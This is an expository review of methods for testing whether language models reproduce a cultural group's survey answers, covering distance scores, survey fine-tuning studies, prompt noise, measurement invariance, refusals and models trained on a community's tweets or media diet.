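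The Wasserstein distance catches this. Imagine the model's answers as piles of sand along the scale. The distance is the least work needed to reshape them into the group's piles, where work is the share of sand moved times the number of steps it travels. Here the half of the sand at 5 has to move four steps down to 1, and the half at 6 has to move four steps up to 10. The total is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, out of a possible 9. For a scale with K points one step apart, the general formula is

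W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

where F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower and G(k) is the model's share. Researchers often divide by K − 1 so that scales of different lengths are comparable, which makes the distance in this example 0.44.

Two other common scores come from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the options, where p is the human share and q the model's. It becomes infinite if the model gives no weight to an answer that some people chose. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and runs from 0 to 1. Neither depends on the order of the options. The table shows the scores of three imaginary models against the divided group.

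| Model's answers | Difference in averages | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 5, half 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Half 2, half 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.31 |

Suppose a group's answers are split evenly between 1 and 10 on a ten-point scale. A model that answers 2 and 9 comes closer to the group than one that always answers 10, but only the Wasserstein distance ranks it higher, because it takes into account how far apart answers are on the scale. Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the better score to the model that always answers 10, because some people in the group gave exactly that answer.

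Many studies use a cruder score, the share of questions on which the model's top answer matches the group's. A model can improve on this score and still be far from the group's actual distribution of answers. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models fine-tuned on different communities' texts. It reduced errors about the top answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its Wasserstein distance from the public was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 for spreading answers evenly over all the options.

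Models also tend to understate how much answers vary within a group, and a developer can hide this by adjusting the model's probabilities. Abels and colleagues widen a model's distribution by replacing each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T) × exp(βr), where r is the answer's position on the scale, T sets the spread and β keeps the average fixed. They chose T for each question using the other questions, and the spread came much closer to the human one. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a model that needs the correction has not learned how divided the group is on a given question.

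### What counts as a good score

A distance of 0.1 means little without something to compare it with. Even a perfect model would not score zero, because a second survey of the same population would give slightly different results. Suh and colleagues estimate this lower bound by repeatedly drawing random samples from the real respondents and measuring how far each one is from the full set. On a test of about 500 questions from Pew's panel of Americans, the lower bound is 0.031 on average. It is higher for groups with fewer respondents, at 0.043 for people who did not finish high school compared with 0.013 for people over 65. Answers spread evenly across the options score 0.178. A model can do worse than that, as Modular Pluralism did, although Suh and colleagues call it an upper bound.

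For a claim about one particular culture, the most informative comparison is often with similar cultures. Libovický rescaled WVS answers to run from 0 to 1 and computed the mean squared difference between countries' average answers, which was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. If a model meant to represent Britain differed from British answers by 0.02 on this measure, the average American answers would represent the British better than the model does.

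### Tests on unseen questions and people

A model that is trained on a survey and then does well on the same survey may have memorised it. Holding back a few questions at random gives limited protection, because surveys ask several questions about related topics. A model trained on Moroccans' views of abortion and homosexuality can make a decent guess about their views of divorce. General models may also have been trained on the results before any fine-tuning. Wightman and colleagues think this is highly likely for the WVS, whose questions and findings have been in print for decades, and they used the European Social Survey instead. That survey is also well known and has been running since 2002, but the wave they chose dates from 2023 and 2024.

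**SubPOP.** Suh and colleagues built the SubPOP dataset and ran one of the more demanding held-out tests with it. They fine-tuned four open models with LoRA on the answers of 22 American subgroups to 3,229 questions from Pew's panel. They then tested the models on Pew surveys whose topics were missing from the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, the distance on the Pew test was 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after fine-tuning. On the General Social Survey, it fell from 0.160 to 0.096. On a scale where evenly spread answers score 0% and the human floor scores 100%, prompting scored 27% on both tests, while fine-tuning scored 57% on Pew and 64% on the General Social Survey.

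The gains extended to groups the models had not trained on. The training data had no separate figures for age groups, but fine-tuning the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, closed about 45% of the gap between prompting and the human floor for these groups, compared with 47% for the groups it had trained on. Suh and colleagues also checked whether the model was using the group's name or had just become better at predicting Americans in general. They asked it to answer as people with one level of education and compared its answers with those of real people with another level. Among real people, disagreement grows with the difference in education. The fine-tuned model's answers showed a similar pattern, unlike the original model's.

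This is good evidence that survey training teaches a model something general about American opinion. But both surveys sample the same country, so the test does not show that the method would work for a culture absent from the training data. Further progress may also be slow, since the team estimates that one of the models would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07, still more than twice the floor.

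Cao and colleagues trained on 46 countries and held out eight African countries, eleven middle-income countries and a block of questions. They report 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average over all the held-out tests rose from 0.613 with prompting to 0.823 with fine-tuning. On a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, the score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for a sample of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the held-out middle-income countries.

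In a control experiment, the team replaced the country in the prompt with a random other one. The fine-tuned model still scored 0.786, so about four-fifths of its improvement did not depend on which country it was supposed to be answering for. Across the seven models in the study, this share ranges from roughly half to nine-tenths. Fine-tuning had mostly taught the models how people in general answer surveys, for example that few choose the most extreme option on a certain kind of question.

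On questions it had trained on, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.881 for the unseen African countries. On new questions, it scored 0.783 for those countries and 0.777 for the ones it had trained on. Training on a country therefore seems to have brought no advantage, though the African countries may just have been easier to predict. The models' answers also varied less from country to country than people's do. Any claim that a model represents a particular nation therefore needs the random-country control. Survey-trained adapters can fail to specialise in much the same way.

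Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, divided the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and asked models to predict each subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions. GPT-4.1, which they prompted but did not fine-tune, was right 57.4% of the time. They also fine-tuned seven small open models on 50 subgroups, such as Buddhists or Malay women, and tested them on 48 unseen combinations, such as Indian Hindus. Fine-tuning raised these models' average accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, from 45% to about 62%. The best model, Sailor2-8B, went from 35.6% to 72.0%.

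The combinations were new to the models, but the questions and most of the people were not. Nearly all of Singapore's Malays are Muslim, so a model that has learned the answers of Malays and of Muslims hardly needs to generalise to predict the answers of Malay Muslims. Every subgroup had the same most common answer on 49 of the 214 questions, so a model could get these right without using the persona. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that predicting one answer per subgroup also leaves out everyone who disagrees with it.

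The untuned models imitated young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans better than others. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served subgroups, but widened the gap in how far off the wrong answers were, which the team expresses as a proportion of the worst subgroup's error. For Malays aged 55 to 64, the average error fell from 31.3% of the scale to 21.5%. For Chinese Singaporeans aged 25 to 34, it fell from 23.9% to 14.5%. The Malays' error fell slightly more in absolute terms, but the proportional gap grew because the Chinese group's error was smaller to begin with. The older Malays benefited from fine-tuning but are still the worst-served subgroup in that comparison.

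### When the scores disagree

Libovický tested how much a study's conclusions depend on its method by prompting four small open models in English, German and Czech. As well as the mean squared difference and the KL divergence, he used a new score, the self-correlation distance, which compares how answers to different questions are correlated in people and in a model. For example, people who want religion to have a stronger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the average answer to every question without reproducing these correlations. Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions across human respondents and across repeated runs of a model, then measured the difference between the two tables of correlations.

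That is roughly what happened with Mistral. The table compares two of the models with American respondents. In these runs, the models explained their reasoning before answering, and the researcher sampled many replies. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| | Mean squared difference | KL divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
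| Between pairs of countries | 0.009–0.069 | 0.07–0.44 | 0.64–0.95 |

By mean squared difference, Mistral's answers were about as close to Americans' as one Western country's are to another's. But its answers correlated with each other far more strongly than people's do. On this second measure, Mistral did worse than Llama 3 and was further from Americans than any two of the human populations were from each other. Researchers who used only the mean squared difference would have concluded that Mistral was a good stand-in for the American public.

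How a researcher collects the answers matters just as much. When Libovický took Mistral's single most likely reply at each step, its mean squared difference rose from 0.022 to 0.188, nearly three times the difference between Germany and Iran. For Llama 3 without written reasoning, sampling replies instead of taking the most likely one improved the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but worsened the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. He found that the mean squared difference takes about 100 samples to stabilize and the KL divergence takes several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed used between one and ten samples.

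These models were small and some are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But anyone who tries several set-ups and scores can still report the most flattering combination. Developers can guard against this by choosing the scores before they see the results and reporting every score. Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, and no distance score corrects for that.

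### Do the questions mean the same everywhere?

Survey researchers do not fully trust the human answers treated as the truth so far, especially when they compare countries. Their main worry is whether a set of questions has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in every population. The weakest form, configural invariance, requires that answers to the same questions vary together in each country. Stronger forms also require that each question be equally closely related to the underlying value in every country, and that people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers wherever they live.

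Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested a well-known index that Welzel built from twelve WVS questions about independence and obedience in children, sexual and reproductive choice, equality of the sexes, and people's say in public life. The index failed even the weakest requirement across ten cultural zones. In every zone, at least one question was only weakly related to the value it was supposed to measure, or was related to it in the wrong direction. The three questions on whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable passed a more lenient test across all the countries.

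Welzel and his colleagues reject this kind of criticism. They argued in 2016 that their indices describe whole societies, so it does not matter if answers to the questions correlate weakly among individuals. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) argued that much of the apparent problem comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in a country picks the lowest answer, the answers vary too little to correlate much with anything. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues) replied that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) then defended the original claim with a mathematical proof and an example, but the dispute is still open.

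How much this matters depends on the claim about the model. If a developer claims only that a model predicts how Jordanians answer a particular question, how they understand the question doesn't affect whether the claim is true. It does matter when someone uses the answers to infer shared values, place the model on a map with other countries, or say that it represents Swedes better than Jordanians. In those cases, it would be prudent to separately report the three questions that passed Sokolov's test. However, some of Tan and colleagues' models refused to answer on certain topics, including homosexuality.

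People also adjust their answers to make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. A woman in a devout village may tell an interviewer that she attends services every week when she goes twice a year. A model that matched the survey perfectly would repeat the exaggeration. The pressure also differs between countries, so some apparent differences in values may be differences in what is safe to tell a stranger. Refusals could help show where this happens, but Cao and colleagues removed them from the data, while Suh and colleagues kept "Refused" as an answer for the model to predict.

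There is a similar gap between what a model answers and what it does. Libovický points out that a model may endorse a value in a questionnaire and then write text that conflicts with it. The Singapore study offers some evidence of this gap. Fine-tuning made the models much better at filling in the questionnaire, but when Tan and colleagues had another model compare their conversational answers with GPT-4.1's, the share judged to express the subgroup's values better was only 2.2 percentage points higher on average than before training.

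### Countries, and groups too small to survey

Most of these studies treat a country as a culture. Rystrøm and colleagues use language instead and assume that a prompt in Danish comes from a Dane. This is reasonable for Danish, but a prompt in Portuguese could come from Portugal or Brazil, which have distinct patterns of values.

Wightman and colleagues compared the default answers of their ten models with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to see how much similarity varied by country. For each person and question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. They averaged this over the questions to get a similarity score. Swedes were the closest to the models and Bulgarians the furthest, with a gap of 0.09. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and Muslims had the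 lowest score of any social group in the study.

The team then tried to predict each person's score. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least about as much as 15 social characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained together. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar social make-up barely changed the differences between countries, so nationality is not just a proxy for wealth or schooling. Even with everything combined, the best predictions explained only 28% to 43% of the variation, leaving more than half to differences between people of the same country and similar background. When the team used only 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. Country is therefore a reasonable unit for claims about political and social attitudes, but a poorer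 one for claims about basic personal values.

Many value traditions are much smaller than a country, and surveys may include few of their members. The WVS sample for Britain has 2,609 people, so a religion with 1% of the population would contribute about 26. Tan and colleagues require at least 30 respondents before they count a subgroup's answer, but that is still a small sample. With 30 people chosen at random, the margin of error for an evenly split opinion is about 18 percentage points either way, so a model could be off by that much without anyone being able to tell from the survey.

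Broad survey labels hide smaller traditions. If a questionnaire records only that someone is Muslim, researchers cannot use it to test whether a model represents the Hanafi school rather than the Shafi'i school. They can find more members of a small religion by pooling data from several countries, but Sikhs in Punjab and Sikhs in Birmingham may differ on the questions being studied. If existing surveys are not enough, the developer has to pay for a new one that specifically recruits members of the tradition, or look for other evidence.

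## Whether a model's survey answers are stable enough to interpret

Every comparison with a survey assumes that the model would give much the same answers if asked again or in slightly different words. Suppose a model is one unit from Sweden on the Inglehart-Welzel map, but a friendlier instruction moves it two units away. Its first position is then no evidence that it has Swedish values, because an equally sensible instruction would have put it elsewhere. Researchers have to rule out this kind of noise before interpreting the position. Most studies of this noise prompted general models rather than fine-tuned ones, so their results are better evidence about the tests than about any fine-tuned model.

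### Three common assumptions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that researchers often make. The first, stability, is that a model's closeness to a culture holds when the test changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. The second, extrapolability, is that closeness on a few issues predicts closeness on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a particular culture. The tests used five of the best models available at the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

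One stability test used 180 questions with four-point scales that people in 15 countries had answered. It reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important", and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's text. These changes should not have affected the answers, but they often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a net shift of one step on just over a third of the questions would exceed that.

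The team also used a hiring task to look for values in the models' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant had effects of up to 0.37. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had effects below 0.09.

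Some of these changes are less trivial than Khan and colleagues suggest. Their hiring manager works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", while the job applicant wants a position that suits the applicant's skills. The hiring manager might sensibly prefer a letter about long-term goals. Reversing the options is a cleaner test, because it gives respondents no reason to change their minds.

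To test extrapolability, the models answered a 24-question survey as typical people from 65 countries, with 13 countries for each model. The researchers grouped the countries using all six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. Agreement rose above 0.8 out of 1 with more dimensions, partly because five of the six dimensions contain most of the same data as the full set. Real people's answers showed the same pattern, which suggests that it isn't specific to language models and that knowing a country is individualist reveals little about its other values.

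The steerability result looks the most damning. When Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical person from a given country, the average distance between models and humans was 6.14 times the distance between one country's people and another's. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Taken literally, these ratios mean that a randomly chosen foreign country would be a better stand-in for Nigeria than a model told to answer as a Nigerian.

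The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because it sets a model's single choice on each question against national averages, which tend to lie close together near the middle of the scale. An individual Nigerian's answers would also be far from the Nigerian average. The studies that fine-tuned models on surveys avoided this problem by comparing full distributions, and they found large improvements over prompting. Prompting's failures here are therefore weak evidence about what fine-tuning can do.

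Khan and colleagues also showed that a test's format can change its result. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had earlier given GPT-4o forced choices between two options and reported that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues offered a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference", it chose that in every comparison among 11 countries. They take this as a sign that the question largely produced the preferences. "No preference" may also be a stock answer from safety training that hides a real preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so neither format should be reported alone.

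### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a model's apparent position on the Inglehart-Welzel map is noise. They built the map from the answers of 88 countries and asked 12 models the ten questions behind it. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, several small open models, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text.

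They measured two sources of noise for each model and question. Seed noise is the standard deviation of the answers when the researcher repeats an identical prompt ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Prompt noise is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instruction, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen". The combative tone included instructions like "Answer the following survey question directly and decisively." The signal is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to that question, and the ratio is

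noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. Of the 117 model-question pairs with a calculable ratio, 49 (42%) were above 1. The median was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. Large commercial models were not always more stable. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

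Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. It moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Qwen2.5-3B also had no question with a ratio above 1, making it arguably the most reliable model in the study. But its position was so far towards secular-rational values that it fell beyond the edge of the chart. Nguyen and Ahmad call their ratio "a reliability check, not a validity check", so Qwen2.5-3B's stable answers don't establish that its position on the map is valid.

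### How to combine the noise

Suppose a model has seed noise of 0.3 and prompt noise of 0.9 on a question where the spread between models is 1.0. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the model fails. But if the two sources of noise are independent, they often partly cancel out, so statisticians add the variances (the squares of the standard deviations), as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) does in its breakdown of error. The combined noise is then √(0.3² + 0.9²) = √0.90, or about 0.95, and the model passes.

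Nguyen and Ahmad know about this alternative and chose the plain sum as a cautious upper limit on a model's noise. If that limit is below the signal, the noise must be too, but if the limit is above the signal, the noise may still be below it. Applying the square-root version to the figures in their full table gives about 37 failures, roughly a third of the pairs, instead of 49. That is still far too many to ignore, so their main conclusion holds, but a model with a ratio of 1.2 should not be treated like one with a ratio of 3.

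### What the ratio uses as its signal

The denominator is a bigger problem because it measures how much the 12 models differ from one another, so models that agree can look unreliable. If the models' averages on a question had a spread of only 0.1 points out of ten, a model whose answers varied by 0.2 points would get a ratio of 2 and fail, even though its answers hardly changed.

The study's figures show a milder version of this. Gemma2-2B had total noise of 1.57 points on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and passed with a ratio of 0.73. With the same noise on the abortion question, which uses the same ten-point scale, it would have failed with a ratio of 1.08, because the models differed less about abortion. Adding one model with unusual answers to the panel would also increase the spread and lower the ratios of all the others.

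A pass can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on the homosexuality question with a ratio of 0.57, but 25 of 29 rewordings of the instruction changed its answer. The researchers could not vary its seed, so its seed noise was recorded as zero on every question, and its true ratios may be higher.

The spread between models is a reasonable signal for ranking models. A developer who claims that a model represents Danes needs to distinguish Danes from other people, so the relevant spread is between countries, as in Khan and colleagues' yardstick. How much noise is acceptable then depends on how narrow the claim is. If national averages on the question have a standard deviation of 2.0, the model with combined noise of 0.95 has a ratio of noise to spread of about 0.5, and its answer can help to place it among the world's countries. But if Danes and Swedes differ by 0.3 points, the noise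 is about three times the gap, and one answer cannot show that the model represents Danes rather than Swedes.

### Refusals

Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their models on the map, which requires answers to all ten questions. Llama3.1-8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B gave none about national pride. The researchers rightly left those model-question pairs out, because counting a refusal as zero variation would have made the models look perfectly reliable.

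They describe the refusals as categorical, but their table shows that AceGPT-7B answered the question about national pride in five of the ten runs with random sampling turned on, and Llama3.1-8B answered the one about homosexuality in three. Whether a model refuses can therefore depend on the settings. A program also has no nationality, so declining to answer the pride question might be the most accurate response.

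AceGPT-7B is the closest thing in the study to a culturally adapted model, but unfortunately its position is missing. As an illustration only, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a neutral value for national pride, which placed the model nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. This result counts against the idea that Arabic training gives a model Arab values, but it isn't enough to reject the idea, because one answer was invented and the test was conducted entirely in English.

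Researchers can also hide refusals by accident when they reword a question. In an earlier version of the study, AceGPT-7B sometimes refused to answer the question about how important God is in its life, so the team asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded question became the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When the team restored the survey's wording, the median fell to 0.95 and the refusals came back.

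Missing answers are rarely random, since models tend to refuse questions on contested subjects. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B failed to give a valid answer to questions about elections 91.3% of the time, even with the original wording. A cultural score for that model would include few answers about elections, and readers would not know this unless the researchers reported the refusals.

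### Scenarios instead of direct questions

One way around refusals is to ask about a concrete decision. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten map questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, the question of how important religion is became a choice about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers read the model's probabilities for the letters A and B rather than a written reply, so the model could not refuse. They assigned the two values to A and B at random to limit any bias towards one letter.

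Three small open models were tested with both direct questions and dilemmas. With direct questions, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10% to 30% when it was given a detailed national persona instead of a brief one, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. The dilemmas produced clearer differences between models. They also moved all three models further towards secular and self-expression values, so switching from questions to dilemmas changes the measured values as well as the refusal rate.

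A clearer answer is useful only if the dilemma measures the same value as the question. A devout Muslim in Denmark might well support elective holidays, because the official ones are Christian. Dang and colleagues tested the match by giving 65 Vietnamese respondents both the direct questions and matching dilemmas. They found a statistically significant relationship for six of the ten values. It was fairly strong for the importance of God (correlation 0.65) and respect for authority (0.58). They found no significant relationship for happiness, national pride, petition signing, or the choice between security and self-expression. Trust was among the six, but its correlation was −0.30, so unless the researchers reversed the coding, people who said they trusted others were less likely to choose the trusting option.

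Dilemmas are therefore a promising supplement to the questionnaire for some values, but they cannot yet replace it. Reading the scores for A and B also has a drawback. Rupprecht and colleagues warn that a model's first predicted piece of text can misrepresent its full reply. A model's answers in the two formats may also disagree. According to *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), a 2025 study compared three ways to measure models' values and found that the results only weakly predicted behaviour in value-laden scenarios.

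### People's answers shift too

It would be unreasonable to demand perfect consistency from a model if people do not have it. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, measured people's consistency using a panel of Americans who answered the General Social Survey in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The difficulty is to separate careless answers from real changes of mind, and they did it with a simple formula:

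reliability = r(2006, 2008) × r(2008, 2010) / r(2006, 2010)

Each r is the correlation between people's answers in two different years. If the answers are noisy but nobody changes their mind, all three correlations will be the same, say 0.7, and the reliability is 0.7. If opinions also drift, the correlation over four years falls below the other two, and dividing by it corrects for the drift.

The median reliability for beliefs and values was 0.706, which means that about 30% of the variation in answers to a typical question was error. Questions on abortion and adult sexual behaviour had reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.90, while the median for questions about race was 0.49. Some models refuse to answer or change their answers on abortion and adult sexual behaviour, even though Americans' answers on these subjects are among the most consistent.

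The order of options also affects people, who tend to favour early options when they read a questionnaire and later ones when they hear it. Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine models for such biases, using 62 World Values Survey questions and over 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, with increases ranging from 5% to more than twentyfold. However, *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* tested 43 models on a US census questionnaire and found a bias in the other direction, towards answers labelled "A". Because the direction of the bias varies between models, no single correction will work for all of them.

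People usually read past typing errors, but Rupprecht and colleagues found that these errors changed many models' answers. Larger models were steadier overall. After a change, the two largest gave exactly the same spread of answers in over half of cases, compared with under 5% for the smallest.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares the stability of models' answers to value questions and factual ones. It measures stability as the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer to a question. This share averaged 0.787 for value questions and 0.849 for factual ones. For value questions, it was 0.888 when the instruction was reworded but only 0.328 when the options were reordered. Reordering also lowered the share for factual questions to 0.485, which is surprisingly low because the models should be able to answer many of them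 correctly. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the researchers tracked the options after moving them.

Human inconsistency does not excuse inconsistency in a model. In a survey of a thousand people, careless answers tend to cancel out, so the average can be accurate even when individual answers are not. Asking one model the same question a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of its answer to that wording, but any bias towards the last option is present every time. The remedy is to vary the wording and the order of the options as well as the seed.

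A model that represented a group might also be expected to change its answers when rewording a question changes the members' answers. This is hard to test because wording effects can differ between countries. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim et al., 2022) attributes one such effect to cultural values. To tell which of the model's changes reflected the group and which were noise, researchers would need an experiment on the group itself, with different people answering different versions of the question.

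### Checks for a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning could reduce these problems or make them worse. Training on thousands of survey questions may steady a model's answers, but if the options always appear in the same order, the model may learn that the second option is popular rather than what the group thinks. A developer can use the following checks to find out which has happened.

1. Write down the questions, language, tone, scoring method and treatment of refusals before seeing any results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan publicly, as many social scientists do, and asking someone else to try to break the conclusion.

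2. Keep the survey's own wording as the main version, then add paraphrases, reversed options, different labels and more than one tone. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, automates several of these changes.

3. Report the noise for each question, and compare it with the difference that the claim depends on. For a model of Danish values, that means the gap between Danes and their closest neighbours.

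4. Put the original model through the same test. Suppose fine-tuning moves the average answer from 4.0 to 4.8, and each model has combined noise of 0.95. With one prompt each, the noise in the difference is 0.95 × √2, or about 1.3, so the change could easily be chance. With 30 independently varied prompts it falls to about 0.25, and a change of 0.8 is convincing. More prompts will not remove a bias that all 30 share, such as a fixed order of options.

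5. Publish the refusal rate for every question, alongside the original model's rate and the share of people who declined to answer. Don't reword a question just to get an answer.

6. Report the results on held-out subjects separately. For a claim about how the model behaves, add scenarios, but only after checking with members of the group that their choices in those scenarios match the values they report.

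## Testing models trained on a community's own writing

A model may predict a survey well because it learned from other survey answers, as the models fine-tuned on survey data did. A harder test is to fine-tune a model only on writing by a group's members and check whether it predicts something about them that others measured separately, such as their answers to a poll. The model then has to infer people's opinions from their writing, without help from questionnaires. This is probably the strongest outside check on a claim of representation, but few studies have carried it out in full, and several replaced the separate measurement with something easier to obtain.

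### Party tweets and a national survey

In *COMMUNITYLM*, an early attempt involving American political parties, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) collected about 4.7 million tweets by Democrats and as many by Republicans. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is very small by current standards, on each set. Their outside measurement was an April 2020 survey by the American National Election Studies, in which 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100.

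GPT-2 can't fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers had each model complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times. A second program scored each completion as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). If the Democratic model's average was higher, the researchers predicted that Democrats had rated Biden more warmly than Republicans had. The best version was right 97.3% of the time over five runs, or on about 29 of the 30 items per run.

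| Method | Accuracy on the 30 items |
|---|---|
| Always answer "Democrats" | 70% |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning, told which party to speak for | 72–77% |
| Search the tweets for the full name and average their sentiment | 86.7% |
| Search the tweets for the surname and average their sentiment | 93.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie without fine-tuning, told which party to speak for | 83.3–93.3% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on each party's tweets | 84.7–97.3% |

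The result is less impressive when compared with simpler methods. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items, so a program that always answered "Democrats" would score 70%. A keyword search for surnames came within about one item of the best fine-tuned model. The ranges in the table come from four ways of starting the sentence, and 97.3% is the score for the one that did best on these same 30 items. Averaged over all four, the fine-tuned models scored 92.3%, slightly below the surname search, although the researchers also had a choice between searching for surnames and full names.

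The best version's typical mistake was on "White people", whom the two parties' supporters rated only 5.9 points apart. The error is forgivable because the smallest gaps are the hardest to predict, but a developer who wants to distinguish Danes from Swedes will face small gaps all the time. Most of the items in this test were easier, such as predicting which party's supporters prefer Donald Trump.

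Jiang and colleagues also ranked the public figures by how warmly each model wrote about them. Both models put Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic nomination in 2020, surprisingly high. The researchers suspect that Twitter's users were unrepresentative. The keyword search supports this, because it ranked him first among Democrats and third among Republicans. The models had apparently reproduced the tweets accurately, but the tweets did not represent the parties well.

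### Learning or looking up

A keyword search is an important control because it shows how much of the answer could be found directly in the text. If a developer can find out what a community thinks of abortion by searching its posts for the word, a correct answer from the fine-tuned model is no evidence that it has learned the community's values in any deeper sense. The search did fail on "illegal immigrants" and "big business", and it did worse with full names than with surnames. A language model has a real but modest advantage with names because it can connect the different ones people use for the same politician.

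The other obvious comparison is with the unadapted model. GPT-3 Curie had not been trained on these tweets, but with one prompt wording it tied with the best keyword search. Current models are trained on far more text about American politics, so a developer repeating the experiment today might find that fine-tuning adds nothing. For a small community that outsiders rarely write about, the unadapted model would be a weaker baseline, and outperforming it would mean more.

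A fine-tuned model can also copy its training data without anyone noticing. Jiang and colleagues found that 65% of the tweets from their best Republican model and 70% of those from their best Democratic model were already in the training data. They had trained on the tweets for ten passes, and they advise using fewer to reduce repetition. Copied tweets can still give a fair estimate of the community's average sentiment, as a random sample of real tweets would, but they don't show that the model could answer a question its community has never discussed.

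Deleting copied text from the output before scoring helps only partly, since paraphrases can escape the filter. A stricter control is to remove every post that mentions a topic before training, then ask the model about that topic. If a model trained on Catholic forums can predict what their members think of surrogacy without having trained on any of their posts about it, it has generalised from their other views.

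### Training on what people read

Most members of a group read and listen more than they publish. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, therefore trained models on news coverage instead of its audience's writing. They started from BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and trained adapters, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. They then tried to predict how each outlet's audience answered four Pew surveys from March to June 2020.

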